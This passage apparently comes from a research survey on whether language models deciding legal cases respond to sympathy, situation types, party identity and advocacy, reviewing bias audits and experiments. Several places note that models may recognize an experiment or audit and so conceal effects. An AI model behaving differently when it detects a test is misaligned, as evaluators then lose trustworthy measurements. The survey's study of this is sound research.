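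GPT-4o may have been indifferent to sympathy because it never learned how sympathy affects judges. Legal texts may contain too little evidence of the effect. Judges in the war-crimes experiment did not mention sympathy in their reasons, and judges outside experiments usually deny its influence in public. Wistrich and colleagues quote Elena Kagan's statement at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that "it's law all the way down", and treat Justice William Brennan, who credited one of his best-known opinions to his empathy for people on welfare, as a rare exception. The professors' mistaken predictions suggest that even experts who know the published law well underestimate the effect of sympathy. GPT-4o made the same mistake about a panel of judges, and may have been repeating what most legal writing implies.

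The students also fit this explanation, because they had learned law largely from books and classes. If working as a judge made people responsive to sympathy, newly appointed judges should have been less responsive than experienced ones in the forgery case. But the gap between the two defendants was 13 points for new judges and 16 for experienced ones, which was not a significant difference. New judges have usually practised law for years, though, so experience as a lawyer could still explain the contrast with students. Students are also used to exams that reward finding the applicable rule, and some may have treated the experiment as an exam.

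Another possibility is that the base model learned to respond to sympathy and post-training suppressed that response. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are both post-trained assistants, so Posner and Saran's results can't show whether the response was suppressed or never learned. Asking GPT-4o to predict other judges' decisions only partly solves this problem. A model could in principle predict favoritism that it wouldn't show in its own decisions, but post-training also affects how an assistant describes judges.

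Running the same design on a base model would be more informative. The researcher would write the case as an unfinished opinion that gives the facts and arguments and stops just before the result. The model's probabilities for "affirmed" and "reversed" would serve as its decision. If "affirmed" became more likely when Vuković replaced Horvat, the base model would be responding to the defendant, even if the finished assistant did not. Probabilities can also reveal an effect too small to change a yes-or-no decision.

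The researcher would also need to add a remorseful Serb and a hateful Croat. The original materials always pair Serbian nationality with the unsympathetic character, so a model might react to nationality because of what it has read about the Yugoslav wars. The human results have the same ambiguity.

A model may also recognize the experiment. The case closely follows a real one, *Prosecutor v. Perišić*, and the experimental materials are available online. GPT-4o probably did not rely on the real case alone, since it would then have tended to give the same answer whichever precedent it received. Recognition of the experiment is a more serious concern because the published abstract calls the defendant's characteristics "legally irrelevant". Even a model that had never seen the study might identify the case as a test, because the war criminal regrets only that too few enemies died. A researcher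 could check by keeping the legal structure and changing the war, the names and the wording. If sympathy affected the model's decisions only in the disguised version, recognition would probably explain the original result.

A related problem is that Horvat's brief openly asks for understanding, which makes it easy for an assistant to label the plea irrelevant and set it aside. In real cases, sympathy often comes from facts that nobody presents as a plea. In the late-renewal case, the shopkeeper's week in hospital could appear in an ordinary chronology, between the date in the lease and the date of the notice. However, the judges in the forgery experiment responded to cues that were just as obvious, so an obvious cue can still produce a sympathy effect in people.

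The strongest reason for caution is that the war-crimes appeal may not have been a close case for GPT-4o. The realists claimed that extra-legal factors matter when the law leaves the result open. The judges treated the appeal as open and were hardly affected by the precedent, but GPT-4o gave the precedent great weight. If it almost always upholds the conviction under *Šainović* and almost always reverses it under *Vasiljević*, sympathy could change few of its decisions. A better test would give the model either no precedent or two equally strong precedents on opposite sides, adjust the case until the model's decisions split about evenly, and then introduce the sympathetic defendant.

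Such a test would also need more than one case. Asking a model to decide the same appeal a thousand times measures its response to that appeal precisely but gives little evidence about how it would decide other disputes. Human judges showed a 16-point effect in the forgery case and no detectable effect in the car accident case, and a model's response could vary just as much between cases.

The published results therefore don't rule out that models have absorbed sympathy. They show only that it did not affect the decisions of two OpenAI assistants asked to judge, in one criminal appeal and one civil case. Both assistants seem to have treated the law as clear.

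### Models as simulated jurors

Models respond more to the defendant when they play jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a collection of 500 fictional American criminal cases in which the right verdict is debatable. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case has two alternative defendants, one who fits a stereotype likely to win empathy from people of a particular political outlook and one who departs from it.

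Wu gave 20 models the profiles of 12 jurors, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and asked for verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. Wu reports about 432,000 decisions, although the full design would produce 480,000. A legal expert rated each charge from 0 (an acquittal) to 15 (the most serious crime), so Wu could measure how far a statement moved a verdict.

The table shows results for six of the models. A positive average means that the statement made verdicts more lenient.

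| Model | Average reduction in severity | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.33 | 14% | 9% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.20 | 6% | 8% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11% | 19% | 70% |

Statements made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models, because simulated jurors often treated regret as an admission or distrusted an emotional speech. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model that Posner and Saran tested, changed its verdicts least often. Some of the changes may be random. Kimi K2 Instruct, for example, became more lenient in 13.7% of comparisons and harsher in 14.0%, which is roughly what random variation between runs would produce.

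Wu then asked which features of the case predicted the change in severity, using the equation

reduction in severity = α + β₁ z(emotional force) + β₂ z(remorse) + β₃ z

Here z puts the three features on a common scale so that their effects can be compared, and each β measures how much its feature matters. Background fit is the juror's political score multiplied by a score for which side of politics is likely to sympathize with the defendant. Both scores run from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal). A juror at +3 and a defendant at +4 have a fit of 12, but if the juror is at −3, the fit is −12.

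In most models, a better fit was associated with a more favorable response to the statement, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Emotional force and remorse had less consistent effects. Remorse helped defendants with some models, hurt them with others and made no clear difference with about half. Conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than liberal ones, whether or not the defendant made a statement.

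These results show that a legally irrelevant affinity can affect recent models' verdicts, but they do not contradict Posner and Saran's. Wu tells the model who the juror is, often including occupation and political views, and asks for a reasonable jury-style judgment. A model that favors a defendant who resembles its assigned juror may just be imitating that person well. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide an appeal on a point of law, where most texts describe sympathy as improper.

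JuryBench also mixes sympathy with legally relevant information. In one case, a defendant accused of concealing a murder weapon said she was protecting her family from retaliation, and the simulated juror changed its verdict to not guilty. Her fear may arouse sympathy, but it may also support a defense of duress, which excuses some crimes committed under threat. Regret can also be evidence when it amounts to an admission. Background fit is a clearer example of an extra-legal factor, but GPT-5.4 created the juror profiles and designed the defendants around political stereotypes. The other models may only be recognizing those stereotypes.

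Wu's method may also hide the kind of decision the realists described. After each verdict, the model checked whether its reasons supported the result and decided again if they did not. This check removes careless answers, but also removes cases in which a juror acts on sympathy and gives legal reasons that do not fully support the verdict.

JuryBench also does not show where the models learned these patterns. News, fiction and political argument contain far more about how conservatives and liberals react to each other than judicial opinions do. For a closer comparison with Posner and Saran's work, a researcher could have a model decide the same case both as an ordinary juror with no stated politics and as a judge sitting without a jury. The defendant's statement would express regret without adding facts or admitting anything, so any change in the verdict would come from the regret.

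## Fact patterns and shared judgments of what is reasonable

Sympathy depends on details about one person, but a situation type recurs across many cases, so a model trained to predict the next word has more examples of it to learn from. The realists' clearest example of a situation type comes from *A Return to Stare Decisis* (1928), by the law professor Herman Oliphant.

### Oliphant's two kinds of promise

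Oliphant looked at court decisions on promises not to compete, in which someone agrees not to open or join a rival business, usually for a set time and within a set area. Some courts enforced these promises and others refused, but the opinions on both sides recited the same doctrine, so their reasoning seemed contradictory. Oliphant then sorted the decisions by who had made the promise and found that the courts had enforced sellers' promises not to compete with the buyers of their businesses, but had refused to enforce employees' promises not to compete with former employers.

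Oliphant thought both groups of decisions were sound. Someone who buys a bakery pays partly for its customers, and loses much of what he paid for if the seller opens another bakery next door. A baker who worked there for wages has sold nothing, and a promise not to compete may keep him from earning a living. Oliphant also pointed out that guild regulations from the period of the employee cases, which the opinions did not mention, made those results sensible. He concluded that legal scholars should study how judges respond to facts and focus less on the reasons judges give.

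Llewellyn turned this into a general method. In 1931 he wrote that realists shared a belief in the value of grouping cases into narrower categories than lawyers had used, because a simply worded rule often covers very different situations. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) he called a judge's grasp of such a category "situation sense". A judge with situation sense first asks what type of problem the case presents and what solution would work for problems of that type, and only then considers the particular parties. For example, "baker who sold his shop" describes a type, whereas the baker's having a sick child is a fact about one man.

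At least one court stated Oliphant's factor openly before he wrote about it. In 1898 the federal appeals judge William Howard Taft listed five kinds of promise that courts generally upheld, including those by sellers of a business and those by employees. For all five, he required a court to find the restraint reasonably necessary before upholding the promise. *Statement By Taft J Of Permissible Restraints*, a section of a treatise on contract law, reproduces the list. But another section, *Promises Ancillary To Contracts Of Employment*, reports that in 1916, twelve years before Oliphant's article, Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, openly treated the two kinds of promise differently.

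The distinction is now ordinary law. Oklahoma's statute on restraints of trade, as the Oklahoma Bar Association describes it, has a general ban with separate exceptions for the sale of goodwill (a business's reputation and customers) and for promises by employees. In January 2026, a Delaware court enforced a five-year promise by the founder and chief executive of a company that had sold for $450 million. According to *When the Deal Closes, the Trade Secrets Don't*, an article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court reasoned that the buyer had bargained for this protection because the seller had built the company and held its customer relationships.

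### A test for language models

Oliphant's comparison suggests an experiment. A researcher would give a model one rule and two versions of a case. The rule might say that a promise not to compete is enforceable if its length and area are moderate. In both versions a baker has promised not to open a bakery within ten miles for three years, and then opens one. In one version he sold his bakery to the person now suing him, and in the other he worked for that person. The quantity to measure is

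type effect = P(enforce | seller) − P(enforce | employee)

with the rule, the length and the area the same on both sides. If the model decides by the stated rule alone, the effect should be zero. Comparison edits, such as turning the bakers into printers, would show how much the answer changes for no good reason.

The rule has to leave the result open, because a model that finds three years clearly moderate will enforce both promises. It also has to make the type of situation irrelevant. If the rule requires only that the promise be "reasonable", a good lawyer would treat sellers and employees differently, and so would a model that had learned only doctrine. A second version of the rule could therefore state that the same standard applies whoever made the promise. If the model treated sellers and employees differently only under the first version, the difference would look like legal skill.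 If it still did so under the second, it would be responding to a fact that the rule had made irrelevant.

Oliphant's own example now makes a poor test because statutes and opinions explicitly distinguish sellers from employees. A model that does the same may only be repeating current law, even when the prompt supplies a different rule. Llewellyn's buyers in a falling market would be a better example, and a newly discovered type that no court or commentator has named would be better still. The Delaware founder was both a seller and a chief executive, which suggests a further check. A researcher could vary how much of the company such a person owned to see whether the model responds to the word "employee" or to what the buyer paid for.

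None of the studies closest to this question included the test. Posner and Saran varied the defendant and the precedent in their war-crimes appeal but kept the type of dispute the same. Four other studies each cover part of the problem. Two search legal texts for situation types, and two examine how models respond when the facts change but the rule does not.

### Whether opinions group by situation type

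If courts respond to types, opinions about the same type should be measurably similar. Bhupatiraju, Chen and Venkataramanan (2024), in *Mapping the Geometry of Law Using Natural Language Processing*, used a program called Doc2Vec to turn federal appellate opinions from 1970 to 2013 into document embeddings. A document embedding is a list of numbers representing a whole text, which Doc2Vec learns by predicting the words in the text. After cleaning, the collection held 173,291 cases and 197,487 opinions.

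When the researchers plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the opinions grouped by year and by broad topic. The topics came from a scheme of seven general issues, each much broader than what Llewellyn meant by a type. The researchers did not look for finer groups within a topic, so their plots don't show whether opinions cluster by situation type.

They also averaged the embeddings by judge. The averages for Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two judges known for economic reasoning, were very similar. But similar wording barely predicted similar votes. Across 9,634 pairs of judges, the regression predicts that two judges with a similarity of 0 agree in 93.0% of the cases they hear together, and two with a similarity of 1 in 95.2%. Similarity accounts for 0.3% of the variation in agreement. Part of the reason is that federal appeals judges rarely disagree. A judge's average style is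 also a crude measure, because two judges may write alike on average and still react differently to a seller and an employee.

The embeddings did carry some information about how another court would respond. When a classifier used them to rank cases by the chance that the Supreme Court would hear them, the top tenth contained 42% of the cases the Court took. Topic could explain much of this result. A closer study of situation types would embed only the statements of facts from opinions that recite the same doctrine, then check whether the resulting groups predict who won.

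### Facts and arguments in precedents

An older study, *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021), did separate the facts from the reasoning, and compared two theories of what makes a past case binding. Lord Halsbury held that later courts must follow the earlier judge's arguments. Arthur Goodhart argued in 1930 that later courts are bound by the facts of the earlier case together with its outcome, partly because many judges give little or no reasoning.

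The researchers used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which print the facts and the legal argument under separate headings. They trained versions of a network called Longformer to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court would find violated. One version received only the facts of the new case. The others also received the outcomes of the precedents the court cited, plus either the facts or the arguments from those precedents. The more the extra text lowered the model's loss on test cases, the more information that text carried about the outcome.

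| Input | Loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the new case | 2.99 | – |
| The same, plus precedents' outcomes and facts | 2.81 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus precedents' outcomes and arguments | 2.68 | 0.31 |

Arguments therefore told the model more than facts did, which favors Halsbury. (The abstract gives 0.38 for arguments and says that facts carried 58% less. The results support 0.31, and 0.18 is 58% of that figure, or 42% less.)

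The pattern reversed for the right to life, the ban on slavery, freedom of religion and freedom of assembly, where precedents' facts were more informative than their arguments. Arguments were more informative for the ban on torture and freedom of expression. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that when a legal concept is hard to define, judges keep their decisions consistent by matching facts. This resembles the realist view that facts matter most where doctrine doesn't settle the case. But few cases concern each of these rights, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

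The design also does not cleanly favor either theory. The model received at most 512 tokens of precedent text, so it missed most of a long judgment. An argument section applies the law to the facts and so repeats many of them. The judges also chose which precedents to cite, perhaps after they knew the result. Goodhart was describing facts that the law makes relevant, so even a clear win for facts would have shown that the court reasons by analogy, an accepted legal method, not that it responds to a hidden factor.

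### The text of a rule and its purpose

Experiments on language models can fix the rule and change the facts directly. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports five experiments that did this with everyday rules, covering 13 models. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant, and its stated purpose is to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. The cases include a blind man's well-trained guide dog, which violates only the rule's text, and a naughty pet monkey, which violates only its purpose. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person broke the rule.

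The first experiment compared 115 people with Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Half of the participants read published stories, and the other half read matching stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended. For people and for all four models, violating a rule's text and violating its purpose each raised the ratings. GPT-4o ignored sympathy in the war-crimes appeal, but these results show that it does not rely only on a rule's wording.

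The researchers expected the new stories to give the same results as the published ones, but among people the effect of violating the text fell from 3.08 points in the published stories to 2.78 in the new ones. It fell in every model too, from a range of about 3.1 to 4.2 points to a range of 2.6 to 3.5. Something in the new stories made the wording of the rule matter less, but the researchers could not identify it. Of the results here, this comes closest to a model picking up an unstated feature of a situation as people do. However, the difference among people was small (p = 0.036), and the unidentified feature may only be a difference in how clearly the stories state the rule's purpose.

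A second experiment used Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and varied the instructions and the direction of the rating scale. Across these variations, text and purpose still had effects, and the median correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was 0.91, with a minimum of 0.77.

Two more experiments concerned time pressure. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who must wait fifteen seconds give more weight to its text. Telling a model about a time limit does not change how long it has, so a model that applies the rule competently should ignore the limit. GPT-4o and Llama ignored it. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5 partly followed the human pattern, and two of the four newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, followed it fully. These effects depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.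 So a model can reproduce a human tendency without the cause that produces it in humans. It might likewise reproduce a judge's reaction to a type of situation without anything resembling the judge's commercial experience.

The last experiment varied how much computation five reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, used before answering. Most changed little. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of violating the text, measured here with a yes-or-no question, fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. In people, extra time increases this effect.

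This work has the structure Oliphant's test needs, but each story states the second factor, the rule's purpose. Courts commonly treat purpose as a legitimate guide to what a rule means, so a model that excuses the guide dog is interpreting the rule. To test situation types with this design, researchers would have to omit the purpose and see whether models still treated the dog and the monkey as people do.

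### Lay judgments that differ from the textbook

A pattern that contradicts written doctrine is better evidence that a model has learned more than the stated rules. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published studies in which ordinary people departed from what law books teach. He used eight models (seven in the study of negligence): Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Chat, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi K2, Mistral Medium and Qwen 3 Max. He presented each version of a story in a separate session with no shared memory, so a model could not compare versions and adjust its answers. In the main version of the experiments, the prompt told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner who leans Democratic. For the first two studies, Arbel counted a replication as successful if the models' ratings moved in the same direction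 as people's.

The first study concerned negligence. Textbooks often explain reasonable care with the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. It makes someone negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the harm it would cause. Omitting a $100 handrail that would prevent a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury is negligent, because the expected harm is $200. What other people usually do is evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the question.

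Christopher Jaeger found that lay people reverse this order. He varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution and whether it was worth its cost, and asked for negligence ratings on a 21-point scale. The models Arbel tested gave the same order as the lay people, but the effects differed in size.

| Change in the story | People | Models playing a person | Models with no role |
|---|---|---|---|
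| Precaution is common instead of rare | 5.0 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Precaution is worth its cost | 1.1 (not significant) | 4.4 | 6.8 |

When assigned roles, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to common practice than to cost. Without assigned roles, the two effects were much closer in size, so the models combined the lay pattern with a sensitivity to cost that people barely showed. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned the importance of cost from doctrinal writing, or that Jaeger's study was too small to detect a real effect in people.

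The second study, from work by Roseanna Sommers, concerned consent. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other about whether the purchase earns points. People said that the lie about points mattered more to the customer (6.31 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale), yet they also rated consent higher in that case (4.72 against 3.68). Seven of the eight models also rated consent higher when the lie was about points, and seven rated that lie as more important. But the models rated consent low in both cases, and their consent ratings differed by an average of only 0.35, about a third of the human difference.

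Arbel presents this as a departure from doctrine, under which a lie about something that matters to the victim undermines consent. But the law also contains a version of the lay distinction, so models could have learned the pattern from legal texts. In footnotes, he cites an American tort rule that makes consent ineffective when the lie concerns the essential character of the conduct, and a contract rule that makes an agreement voidable when the lie is material, meaning the agreement stands unless the victim cancels it.

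The third study concerned a $2.99 fee that appeared only in a contract's fine print after the seller had promised no fees. Lay people thought the fee was likely to be enforceable, but rated it lower on consent and lowest on fairness. All eight models gave the same order, but so did the legally trained respondents in the original study, so the order can't show whose views the models had learned. Five models' ratings were closer to those of lay people and three models' ratings were closer to those of the legally trained respondents, a split that chance would easily produce.

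In all three replications, a model trained on text about the original studies, which appeared in 2020 and 2021, could reproduce the published differences. Using separate sessions stops the model from comparing the versions of a story, but it doesn't prevent this. Nunes and colleagues wrote new stories for this reason. As with Wu's simulated jurors, a model that imitates an assigned person well may still decide differently as a judge.

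### Legal skill or lay intuition

Arbel attributes his results to everyday discussion in the models' training data, where people argue about carelessness and unfair fees without mentioning the Hand formula. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it. He leaves comparing base and post-trained models to future work, so the results could also come from legal text or post-training.

These intuitions may also not be extra-legal. A model that gives weight to common practice in a negligence case is using a consideration that the law admits, though perhaps too heavily. Situation types can be legally relevant too, since lawyers learn to distinguish precedents on their facts, and a model that never responded to a difference between a seller and an employee would apply precedent badly. Sensitivity to a fact pattern counts toward absorption only if the applicable rule excludes the pattern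 and the model learned the sensitivity from legal text.

The most informative test would use a type of situation to which judges and lay people react differently and for which the doctrine mentions neither reaction. Fine-print contracts may provide one, because lay people in the fine-print study were more likely than legally trained respondents to expect courts to enforce the fee. If courts regularly declined to enforce a kind of contract that most lay people would enforce, while reciting a rule that binds everyone who signs, a model that followed the courts would depart from both the stated rule and common opinion. It would most likely have learned to do so from the decided cases, which researchers could confirm by training otherwise identical models with and without those cases.

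## Party identity, procedure and advocacy in models' decisions

A model whose decisions vary with the type of dispute may just be reasoning well. It is harder to defend a prison sentence that depends on the judge's wealth, or a ruling that depends on which side's argument comes first. The defendant's character did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in Posner and Saran's war-crimes appeal, but researchers who varied many features across many cases have found that these features often affect models' decisions, usually by small amounts and not always in the direction expected from human bias.

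### An audit built from Chinese judgments

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, built a data set called JudiFair by editing 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments to change one feature at a time. They chose 65 features, which they call labels, that should not affect a sentence. Of these, 25 concern the crime, the defendant or the victim, such as the defendant's sex and savings. The other 40 concern procedure, including the level of the court, whether the trial is broadcast online, and the personal characteristics of the judge, prosecutor and defense lawyer. The labels have 161 possible values, and JudiFair contains one version of each judgment for each value, for a total of 177,100 case descriptions.

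A typical edit is one plain sentence saying, for example, that the defendant is female or that the judge has no savings. For some labels, the researchers excluded crimes where the feature can be legally relevant, such as bribery when they varied a person's occupation.

The study tested 16 models, mostly small or mid-sized, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini Flash 1.5 and Qwen2.5 72B, which newer models have since overtaken. The prompt told each model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to return only the sentence, without explanation. The main results come from 15 models at temperature 0, the setting that makes output least random.

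### The three measures

These invented figures, in months, illustrate how the study measures unfairness.

| Judgment | Real sentence | Model's sentence, male defendant | Model's sentence, female defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 64 |

Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which the edit changes the model's sentence, here two out of three, or 67%. It does not measure whether the changes favor anyone.

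Bias is a systematic shift in one direction. Hu and colleagues estimate it with a regression:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × edit + β(judgment) + error

In the example, "edit" is 1 for the female version and 0 for the male one. The fixed effect β(judgment) gives each judgment its own baseline, which accounts for everything the two versions share, such as the crime and the amount stolen, so α measures the effect of the edit. With two versions of every judgment, α is the average difference in log sentence length between them. The differences are 0, −0.102 and −0.088, so α is −0.063, and the model gives women sentences about 6% shorter. Because the lengths are logged, a change from 10 months to 11 counts about as much as one from 100 to 110.

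Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's errors are larger for one group than for another. The errors average 6 months for the male versions (2, 6 and 10) and 3 months for the female versions (2, 3 and 4). A model can be biased without this imbalance. If the real sentence were 25 months and the model gave a man 30 and a woman 20, both errors would be 5 months.

The error measure is the least convincing of the three. If the real defendant in judgment B was a man, 24 months is what a judge gave a man, and nobody knows what the same judge would have given a woman. The measure also overlaps with bias, because the models' sentences were generally much too harsh, differing from the real ones by 65 months on average, so a shorter sentence for any group was usually more accurate. GLM-4, for example, gave penniless defendants sentences 5% shorter than defendants with a million yuan in savings,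 and its average error for them was about three months smaller.

### How many labels mattered

In the median model, changing a label changed the sentence in 17% of judgments. The figure ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B. Some of these changes are random, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt even at temperature 0.

The count of biased labels is more informative. The 65 labels require 96 comparisons, since a label with three values needs two. Hu and colleagues used a 10% significance level, at which chance alone would make about 9.6 comparisons significant. The models had 12 to 39 significant labels, with a median of 26, and in 14 of the 15 models the number was too high for chance to explain. Fourteen models also showed more imbalanced inaccuracy than chance would produce. Procedural labels were significant about as often as the others (40% against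 39%), so an audit that varied only the defendant and victim would have missed much of the effect.

### The direction of the effects

The table shows how many models gave significantly longer or shorter sentences after each change. It uses the study's detailed results at temperature 0, with the logarithms converted to percentages.

| Change in the case | Longer sentences | Shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|
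| Defendant is female instead of male | 6 models (4% to 11%) | 3 models (3% to 4%) |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority instead of Han Chinese | 2 models (2% to 4%) | 6 models (6% to 13%) |
| Defendant has no savings instead of a million yuan | 1 model (8%) | 8 models (2% to 12%) |
| Defendant's household registration is in another province | 2 models (1%) | 2 models (2%) |
| A high court hears the case instead of a primary court | 11 models (2% to 10%) | None |
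| Judge is homosexual instead of heterosexual | 2 models (3% to 10%) | 7 models (2% to 8%) |

Ten percent of a three-year sentence is between three and four months. The smallest effects may reflect only a general sensitivity to wording. Changing the time of the crime from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. shortened sentences by 1.5% to 3% in three models, although few people would expect a bias based on the time of day.

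Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human judges, but their detailed results offer little support for this. Twice as many models gave women longer sentences as gave them shorter ones, yet they say that when the defendant's sex matters, models generally treat women more leniently, as people do. The human study they cite for comparison, by McCoy and Gray (2007), looked at jurors in a child sexual abuse case, not Chinese judges.

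Jiang and Kuang (2018), cited in the JudiFair paper, found that Chinese courts punish migrants from the countryside more harshly. JudiFair instead tests whether a defendant is registered in another province, a slightly different factor, and the four significant effects are tiny and evenly split in direction. For ethnicity, most of the significant effects are the opposite of what discrimination against minorities would produce. Research on human judges also finds that they may see people who go to court without a lawyer as less competent and treat them less favorably. In JudiFair, the type of legal representation rarely mattered, though GLM-4 gave defendants with appointed lawyers sentences about 2% shorter than it gave those with private lawyers.

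Post-training that discourages prejudice might explain the shorter sentences for minority and poor defendants. It would not explain the longer sentences for women.

### What the results suggest about the source

Of the results in the table, the effect of court level best fits the explanation that models learn from judgments. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so the sentences they impose tend to be longer. A model that learned this correlation would give a longer sentence when told that a high court was hearing the case, even if the facts were the same. All 11 significant effects are in this direction. A model could learn the correlation from judgments even if no judge were biased, and could also learn it from any text explaining which courts hear which cases.

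Hu and colleagues found that models whose sentences were closer to the real ones had more biased labels. This is what one would expect if a model learned human sentencing and human bias together, and they see it as further evidence of learning from judgments. In the published figures for the 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of biased labels is about −0.70. But much of this comes from one model, LFM 40B, which had the largest error and the fewest biased labels. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.42, which could easily be chance with 14 models.

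Random output could also produce this pattern. A model that answers erratically makes larger errors, and its inconsistency makes a steady bias harder to detect. Hu and colleagues found that less consistent models had fewer significant labels, and that raising the temperature, which adds randomness, reduced the number further, from 39 to 12 for Phi 4. The model with the smallest average error, a version of DeepSeek R1, had only 22 biased labels, probably because its answers were also among the least consistent.

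Judgments are probably not the only source of these effects, because models also respond to labels that judgments hardly ever record. Chinese judgments do not normally mention the judge's sexual orientation or savings, so a model can't have learned from them how gay judges or judges without savings sentence. Yet labelling the judge as homosexual significantly changed the sentence in nine models, seven of them in the same direction, when chance would produce one or two significant results. The models may have learned from news, fiction or online argument to associate gay people with liberal views, and therefore gay judges with leniency. The models are not fully independent, though, because some come from the same developer and many probably share training text.

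The results for the judge's savings are less consistent. Six models gave longer sentences when the judge had no savings and three gave shorter ones, including LFM 7B, whose sentences fell by about 40%. An effect that large and isolated looks more like a fault in one model than a widely shared stereotype. Models may also be reacting to how odd it is to be told about the judge's finances.

Models from China and the United States did not differ consistently in fairness. If Chinese judgments were the main source of the effects and Chinese developers trained on more of them, the Chinese models should probably have shown more bias, but nobody outside these companies knows how much Chinese court text each model was trained on. Training otherwise identical models with and without JudiFair's source judgments would show more clearly whether models learn the effects from judgments. If they do, including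 the judgments should change the effects of labels that judgments record, such as the defendant's sex, much more than the effects of labels that judgments omit.

### Audits in other countries and fields

No audit of comparable size appears to exist for bail decisions, or for sentencing outside China. The closest work on asylum, *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), covers immigration decisions more generally. It reports that ChatGPT has safeguards against unintentional discrimination but still shows stereotypes about nationality and a preference for privileged groups. In JudiFair, by contrast, most of the affected models favored the poorer defendant.

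Language can also change the result. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how eleven models ranked the urgency of emergency calls. The religious appearance of the people involved had the largest effect, followed by their gender and race. Gender bias was much larger in Mandarin, and race bias was larger in English. This difference would be surprising if the bias came only from post-training that worked the same way in every language. It fits better with models learning different associations from the text in each language. Those associations need not come from legal text, since the racial associations found in American judicial opinions are even stronger on the English-language web.

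Several audits have not found the disparities they tested for. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. To check that the method could detect bias, they planted artificial biases, and the measured disparities grew with the size of the planted bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) also did not find the disparities that researchers have documented in people's assessments of pain.

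Vohra and Ravikiran's other findings show why audits are hard to compare. Being listed first had as large an effect in a candidate's favor as any demographic effect they measured. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them in side-by-side rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognized an obvious audit almost every time. JudiFair presents each version separately, so models can't compare them directly, but a sentence saying that the judge is bisexual makes the purpose of the test fairly easy to guess. As in the war-crimes appeal, that could hide some effects.

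### How much the advocate matters

Judges are supposed to respond to arguments, so a model that changes its decision after reading a better argument may be deciding as a judge should. The advocate becomes an extra-legal factor when skill at presentation, rather than the legal merits, decides the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the choice of advocate affects models acting as judges.

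One study used 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The judges were 20 set-ups, which were different models or the same model with more or less reasoning. Each read the facts and opposing arguments from two of the four models, then chose a winner.

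Each advocate argued both sides at random, so the merits should even out over many trials. If the arguments had no effect, each advocate would win half the time. Persuadability between two advocates is therefore the distance from an even split:

persuadability = |wins of first advocate − wins of second advocate| / (2 × number of trials)

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a value of 0.25, and one that wins all of them gives 0.5. The stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of trials on average across all pairs, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, it won between 63% and just over 90% of trials.

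Suttle and Lillis added two tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they asked the judge for a decision without any arguments, then supplied an argument for the opposite side only.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most unequal pairing | Decisions that changed when the order changed | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
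| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

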